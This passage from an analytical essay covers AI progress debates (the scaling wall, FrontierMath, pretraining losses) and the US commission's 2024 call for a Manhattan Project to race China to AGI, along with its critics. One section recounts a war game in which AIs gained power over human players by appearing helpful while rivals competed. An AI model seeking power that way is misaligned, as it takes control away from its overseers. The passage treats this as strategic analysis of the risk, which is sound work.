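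FrontierMath was useful in this argument because models scored below 2 per cent on it, which left plenty of room for improvement to show. They scored that low even though Epoch AI had let them think at some length, write Python programs and run experiments. The same models scored over 90 per cent on older mathematics tests. The eminent mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to “resist AIs for several years at least”. If progress in reasoning had stalled, scores on FrontierMath would stay low.

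### How Mowshowitz's answer changed

In #90 Mowshowitz tried to explain why people at the AI companies were predicting AGI soon while journalists reported disappointment. He suggested that the predictions might be hype, or that the reports might be nonsense written between two generations of models. The models might also be improving in ways most people hadn't noticed, or people might have come to expect so much that rapid progress looked slow to them.

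Mowshowitz's best guess was that pure scaling of the old kind was hitting a wall, but that progress remained rapid because the companies were developing other methods, starting with o1. He thought there was a substantial chance that progress would become a lot harder. Even then, he expected AI to keep improving quickly for a while and to matter far more than standard economic forecasts implied.

As a forecast this was hard to get wrong, since it covered both a slowdown and continued speed. *AI #91* was more precise. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had predicted that AI would get better at specialised technical tasks that most people don't know about, so that progress would seem to stand still. In reply, Mowshowitz separated three things that people call progress:

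- People learn to use existing models better and to work around their failures. He was certain this would happen and would raise productivity a great deal, but it was also what a lack of progress in AI itself would look like.
- Developers find general ways of fixing and enhancing a model's performance without making it fundamentally more intelligent. He didn't know how far this could go.
- The central capabilities of the best models increase. This was what most people had learned to call progress, and what worried him.

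He pointed out that Achiam's prediction could come true even while the central capabilities slowed down.

In December 2024, he opened *AI #94* by saying that “capabilities are not hitting a wall”, and that one could now say so confidently. Four weeks earlier he had been highly uncertain. But a later section of the same issue, “Scale That Wall”, suggests that he was mostly answering a different question, about what models could do by any method and not about the returns to pre-training alone. The section discussed an article by Dylan Patel, Daniel Nishball and AJ Kourabi of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who remained firm believers in scaling. Mowshowitz summarised their view as “yes scaling pre-training compute stopped doing much”, largely because of data, with plenty of other ways to scale. He had made the same distinction in #90.

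His confidence had grown too, though his evidence was weaker than his tone suggested. He cited several new products, including the full version of o1 and several models from Google, yet reported that most of his own commenters were unimpressed with o1. He also cited rising “capacity density”. A new paper estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance was halving every 3.3 months, and Meta claimed that its new 70-billion-parameter Llama was as good as its old one with 405 billion. These figures show that small models were catching up with large ones, but not that the largest were getting better. In the same issue, he called an “AI winter”, a period of actively disappointing progress, “not so unlikely”.

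The SemiAnalysis article also contradicted Bloomberg about Claude 3.5 Opus. According to the article, the model had scaled as it should, and Anthropic was using it privately to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Sonnet. SemiAnalysis said Anthropic hadn't released it because doing so made no economic sense. Mowshowitz doubted this, because Anthropic could have charged whatever the computing time was worth. He thought it more plausible that a company might keep a strong model to itself so that competitors couldn't benefit from it. In January 2025 Amodei denied that Anthropic had used any larger model to train 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, and the reason remains unclear.

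Other people drew much larger conclusions from the reports. In December 2024, Casey Newton's Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* described sceptics as reasoning that scaling brings diminishing returns, that the limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never recover its investment. The second step is the weak one. Gary Marcus, the psychologist whom Newton associated with this view, was more careful when Newton wrote to him. He said that AI would definitely improve, but that any improvement in generative AI would probably come from things “beyond more data and compute”. On that narrower point, his view was similar to Mowshowitz's.

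### Orion, o3 and FrontierMath

In February 2025 Altman confirmed that OpenAI was about to release Orion, its largest model, as GPT-4.5. It performed as the press had described. OpenAI reported a score of 36.7 per cent on the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o. That was a big gain from a larger pretraining run, but o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, scored 87.3. OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

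Reasoning models had meanwhile changed the results on FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024, eight days after #94, OpenAI announced o3 and said it had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. About a quarter of the problems were also no harder than olympiad or undergraduate questions, as Epoch AI's lead mathematician explained. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored around 10 per cent, which was still at least five times the best result of November 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 40 per cent for GPT-5.2.

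Sutskever repeated his view at a conference in December 2024, saying that pretraining as we know it would end because “we have but one internet”. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research had returned. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini team, disagreed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he credited the model's gains to better pretraining as well as better post-training, and wrote that there were “no walls in sight”. Both men had a commercial interest in their views, since Vinyals was promoting a product and Sutskever was running a company founded on a different approach.

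### The losses, two years later

Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which gave the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted AI developers to use the measure when agreeing on limits to the pace of development. On 4 December Anthropic's losses were published in response by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous.

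OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Raschka took the data as proof that pretraining had never plateaued. He wrote that it had merely been boring while attention went to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference on the same graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby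 Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI's test sample was small.

The exception helps to reconcile the two readings. A report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

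| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four, so a larger pretraining run still helped. But o1 improved on GPT-4o by more than GPT-4.5 did, with no change in loss. OpenAI therefore had little reason to keep building its products on bigger and more expensive models. The flat stretch of its graph partly reflects that decision and doesn't prove that scaling had stopped working.

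Anthropic's figures for the same period look similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 upgrade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, but Anthropic's mid-sized models kept improving during the months of the scaling debate with no measurable gain in pretraining.

Overall progress had probably sped up before the November reports. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a smaller acceleration, starting in October. Nobody could have known about the speedup at the time, because it takes results from many later models to confirm that the growth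 rate has changed.

### Kaplan's account

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss "does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning". A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

More surprisingly, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic co-founder had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more,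 since the claim covers only “most” of the models.

The last row of the Chinchilla table, at 5.9 × 10^25 operations, is already in this range. A model built to the 2022 recipe at that scale would almost certainly be far less capable than a frontier model of 2026, so the size of the run can't explain the difference. Developers have improved the recipe, which in the formula means better constants, and have added reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. People who forecast AI progress by extrapolating the size of training runs were tracking only some of its causes.

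Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. But he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model. That was the reporting threshold in the Biden order, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use it to define frontier models.

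## The call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its annual report, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a race to AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings and send Congress nonbinding recommendations each year.

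Some of the commission's recommendations become policy anyway. The second on the 2024 list was to abolish the "de minimis" exemption, which let parcels worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. Mowshowitz thought this might be an even crazier idea than the first. Trump ended the exemption in 2025, and Congress voted to repeal it the same year. Many others had wanted this too, so the commission doesn't deserve all the credit, but its lists are a fair guide to what China hawks in Washington hope to do next.

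### What the commission asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, recommends that Congress “establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program” to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and that would “surpass the sharpest human minds at every task”. That is a much higher bar than matching an ordinary person, and close to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

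The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the government would not have built the system itself. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the details were up to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also used contracts with industry.

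The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give a “DX” rating to items throughout the AI supply chain. The rating is part of a system that gives the government priority when it buys goods for national defence. Under the procurement rules in *Subpart 11.6*, orders rated DO take preference over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take preference over both. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) requires suppliers to accept rated orders, fill them regardless of their other commitments, and not charge extra. Most Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, but according to a guide for industry from NDIA, a defence trade association, very few programmes get a DX.

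If a chipmaker has already sold next year's entire output, a DX order for 50,000 processors goes to the front of the queue, and the customers who were expecting those processors have to wait. Dean Ball warned that a government which used this power aggressively would have a command economy in chips and data centres. The rating also doesn't increase the supply of chips. American AI and cloud companies were already buying most of the best ones, so a DX order would mostly have moved chips from one American developer to another.

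### The argument for racing

The recommendation makes sense only if AGI is near, if the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, and if China is racing to be that country. A state programme would also have to be faster than private companies, and the gain would have to be worth the danger. The commission argued for very little of this, and others made the better arguments.

The recommendation gave no reason to think AGI was close. Kuiken told Axios only that AGI “seems to be the direction that everyone is headed”. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 was the obvious support, though press reports about disappointing training runs had appeared only days earlier. But Ball opposed the recommendation even though he also expected AGI soon, so timing was not the main disagreement.

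The commission wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, would tip the balance of power in its favour. It didn't explain why AGI would reward the first mover. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. History supports that, but rivals have also caught up, as Germany and the United States did after Britain industrialised.

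Aschenbrenner had a stronger argument, because he described how a small lead could become a huge one. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, he argued, millions of copies could fit a decade of progress into a year, and a lead of a few months would become a lead of many years in weapons. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far better technology beat a large Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war. If AI research doesn't speed up like this, a lead of a few months is worth much less.

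The commission found that China was making rapid progress and investing heavily, with both government-led and “ostensibly private” efforts to build advanced models. It also found that the United States was ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. Helberg went further and told Reuters that “China is racing towards AGI”. Kuiken argued more carefully that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't rely on its intelligence agencies to notice first. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it would justify a race whatever China was doing, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

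The claim that a government project would be faster got the least support. Helberg mentioned quicker permits for data centres, which Congress could provide without any project. Aschenbrenner thought only the state could protect the most important secrets from Chinese spies. That is a good argument for better security to keep a lead, but not a reason to think a government would gain one sooner.

The commission didn't discuss the danger. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that there were definitely risks to confront. He addressed who should control AGI, but the worry is that nobody would. Aschenbrenner did take that worry seriously, but he relied on whoever was ahead slowing down when it mattered, and a project that Congress had funded to win a race might be very hard to stop.

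### The objections

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, went through the 793-page report looking for evidence that China was racing to AGI. *AI #91* reports that he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections that recommended an American race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who often talks to Chinese AI experts, didn't know of any such evidence either.

Ball was disappointed that the commission had put such a radical step at the top of its list without weighing any trade-offs. He suspected that some members had inserted it to test the public's reaction. The long chapter on technology competition didn't mention the idea, and the wording seemed unlike the rest of the report. He quoted the phrase “usurp the sharpest human minds”, which reads “surpass” in the commission's executive summary. Kuiken later told Axios that he had “put this idea on the table”, which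 supports Ball's guess that it came from a commissioner and not from the research. But the vote was unanimous, so the other commissioners approved it too.

Samuel Hammond, who had argued for Trump on AI safety grounds, worried about how China would respond. He thought the report had started a race at a time when people understood very little about controlling powerful AI. He wrote that America was already winning through its private companies, and that if the government made AGI an explicit security goal, China might see itself losing and take military action against Taiwan first. Hammond's warning follows from the commission's own premises, provided Beijing believes as firmly as the commission did that AGI would give a decisive advantage.

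Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the most interesting objection. He argued that China wasn't racing to AGI and was content to let the Americans take the risks and then catch up cheaply. He drew on a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just been to China and had long praised Chinese science. Gwern took from Hsu that Chinese scientific culture discouraged daring leaps but was very good at following up a proven result once the government ordered it. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposted his thread for effective altruists.

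In that case an American project could start the race it was supposed to win. Gwern argued in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that winning might not achieve much. If the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, other countries will know it can be done and have strong reasons to copy it. The winner must then either stop them, perhaps by force, or let them catch up. Mowshowitz replied in his next roundup that the winner would presumably use its lead to build superintelligence and then do whatever it chose, if everyone was still alive and the winner was still in control, which he called “big ifs”.

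Gwern may have read too much into Hsu's remarks. One reader of *Gwern on creating your own AI race* went back to the transcript and found that Hsu had described a "quiet confidence" that nothing America did would stop China's rise, and that China would manage to train its AI despite the chip controls. People with that confidence may still be competing with America. Hsu's impressions also came from private conversations, so nobody else can check them.

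### Mowshowitz and the missile gap

Mowshowitz told readers not to take the recommendation too seriously as policy, since the commissioners weren't senior and Congress was nowhere near doing what they asked. He joked that a real Manhattan Project would start by not telling anyone. But he also saw “a clear attempt to shift the overton window”, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. An official document had now called for a race to AGI without mentioning that anything could go wrong.

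This shift began before the commission's call. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT came out, people in American policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The Biden administration already thought partly in those terms, and the commission added a public demand for money.

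"This is the 'missile gap' once more," Mowshowitz wrote. In the late 1950s many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviets had very few and the United States was ahead. But the mistaken belief had helped to produce an arms race. Kennedy, by then president, kept building missiles anyway, and the Soviets spent the rest of the decade catching up.

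The comparison is imperfect, because the commission never claimed that China was ahead. Its doubtful claim was about China's intentions, which satellite photographs can't reveal, so a mistake is harder to correct. This was partly why Mowshowitz wanted the government to “Pick Up the Phone”, his slogan for talking to Beijing before assuming the worst. Three days before the report came out, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was very modest, but it showed that the two governments could discuss the subject. Mowshowitz accepted that America might eventually be forced into a national project, but he thought that starting one now would be premature, and he doubted that the government could run it well even apart from safety.

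### DeepSeek's nine weeks

DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview the day after the report. Like o1-preview, the model scored better on AIME competition problems the longer it reasoned, but DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, let users read the whole chain of reasoning. Ball called it the first credible Chinese replication of o1's approach. He also wondered whether it was already available to Chinese consumers, because China's approval process might then mean DeepSeek had finished it at least a month earlier.

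The nine-week gap probably makes DeepSeek look closer to OpenAI than it was. OpenAI had been working on this kind of reasoning long before it released o1-preview, and it is easier to build something once another company has shown it can be done. Still, DeepSeek built its model without seeing o1's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a paper explaining the method, and the model roughly matched the finished o1 on many tests.

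Kuiken could fairly say that DeepSeek's result was the kind of surprise he had warned about. It also fit Gwern's view, since DeepSeek had followed quickly rather than led. It counted most against the expectation that a national project would produce a lasting lead, because a leader has little time to use a major advance if a rival can copy it within months.

Some readers concluded that the sceptics had been wrong about China. Lovely replied under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that he had never said China was definitely not racing. He had asked why the evidence, if there was any, wasn't in the report. Elsewhere, posting as garrison, he distinguished a Chinese state race to AGI from Chinese companies quickly following American ones. DeepSeek, for example, belonged to a private hedge fund. Its founder had said openly that AGI was the goal, but that is little evidence of what Xi wanted.

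### What the war game added

Mowshowitz played Daniel Kokotajlo's war game that weekend at The Curve, and it bears on what the winner of a race to AGI would gain. In the game, the government combined the American AI companies into a single project, much as Aschenbrenner expected. Playing Altman, Mowshowitz gave OpenAI's safety team roughly what it insisted on but gave alignment no more attention than he thought Altman would have. He lost a power struggle over the project on a die roll and switched to playing Elon Musk. When players took their concerns to the president, she was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to have worked.

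The AIs gained power without needing to deceive anyone, because they seemed helpful and well-intentioned and the players feared their rivals. A national project might remove this competitive pressure between American companies, but not between countries, where a public race would increase it. Kuiken's preference for American control assumes that the American government would still be making the decisions by then.

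### From AGI to data and open models

Congress never set up the programme, and the commission turned to other subjects. Its 2025 report called for a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By August 2026 Kuiken was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, in remarks to Reuters carried by 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). He had just led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years and complained that the hosts had refused many of the meetings it wanted.

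The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, cover data and China's attempt to control the whole chain from chips to models. The recommendations summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) include security checks on Chinese open-weights models in sensitive uses and a rule that exporters of advanced chips must certify that sales to China won't leave American buyers short, but they don't include an AGI project.

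On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called “comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project”. The Energy Department, which inherited the original project's laboratories, runs the mission. The order directed the department to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mission was a partnership with industry, as Kuiken had wanted, but its purpose was to speed up science, and the order did not call for building AGI.

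### What China seems to want

A later paper by the commission's staff weakened the case for its recommendation. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) wrote that China pursues "general AI", by which its officials mean broadly capable systems for raising productivity, not machines that rival the human mind. The Chinese term can be translated as either "general AI" or "AGI", so American readers can easily mistake a document about factories for a plan to build AGI. According to Luong, Chinese leaders expect to win through cheap, widely used open models and the industrial data their use produces.

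Spending figures support the same conclusion. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate for China was $98 billion. The largest American training run in the paper's comparison used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one. But export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or was forced into it, while Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities.

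American hawks now describe something similar. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two Republican chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, and that Beijing was giving models away to make other countries dependent on them. A separate House investigation, covered in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), found that Beijing wanted control of the full range of AI technology, partly to strengthen its military. China is clearly competing hard, and its government may have plans that outsiders can't see, but the public evidence still fits Gwern's description of China as a fast follower better than Helberg's description of a race.

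### Is a race self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman gave the fullest answer to the commission in *The Manhattan Trap*, published in January 2025. They granted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understood this. They argued that a country about to lose the race would therefore have strong reasons to attack before it ended. Racing would also leave both sides less time to make their systems safe, and a successful project would concentrate so much power that it could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

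They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too, so verification can solve the problem. Which dilemma applies depends on how leaders judge the danger. A president who thinks the chance of losing control is tiny, and expects to win without a war, faces a prisoner's dilemma. Verification has also become harder, because Kaplan's disclosure about training runs means inspectors would have to look for smaller projects.

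Two months later Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wang had recently bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war, but all three opposed a Manhattan Project. They argued that China would see it and try to stop it, first by spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking the data centres. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. They also proposed controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and investment in America's chip industry.

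Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment when a rival must act. Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly, and a government could hide or disperse its computers if it feared an attack. Hendrycks answered critics by arguing that the temptation to sabotage a rival exists whether or not anyone adopts sabotage as a doctrine, so governments would do better to discuss what they would and wouldn't tolerate. That is a persuasive argument for talks, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace if talks failed.
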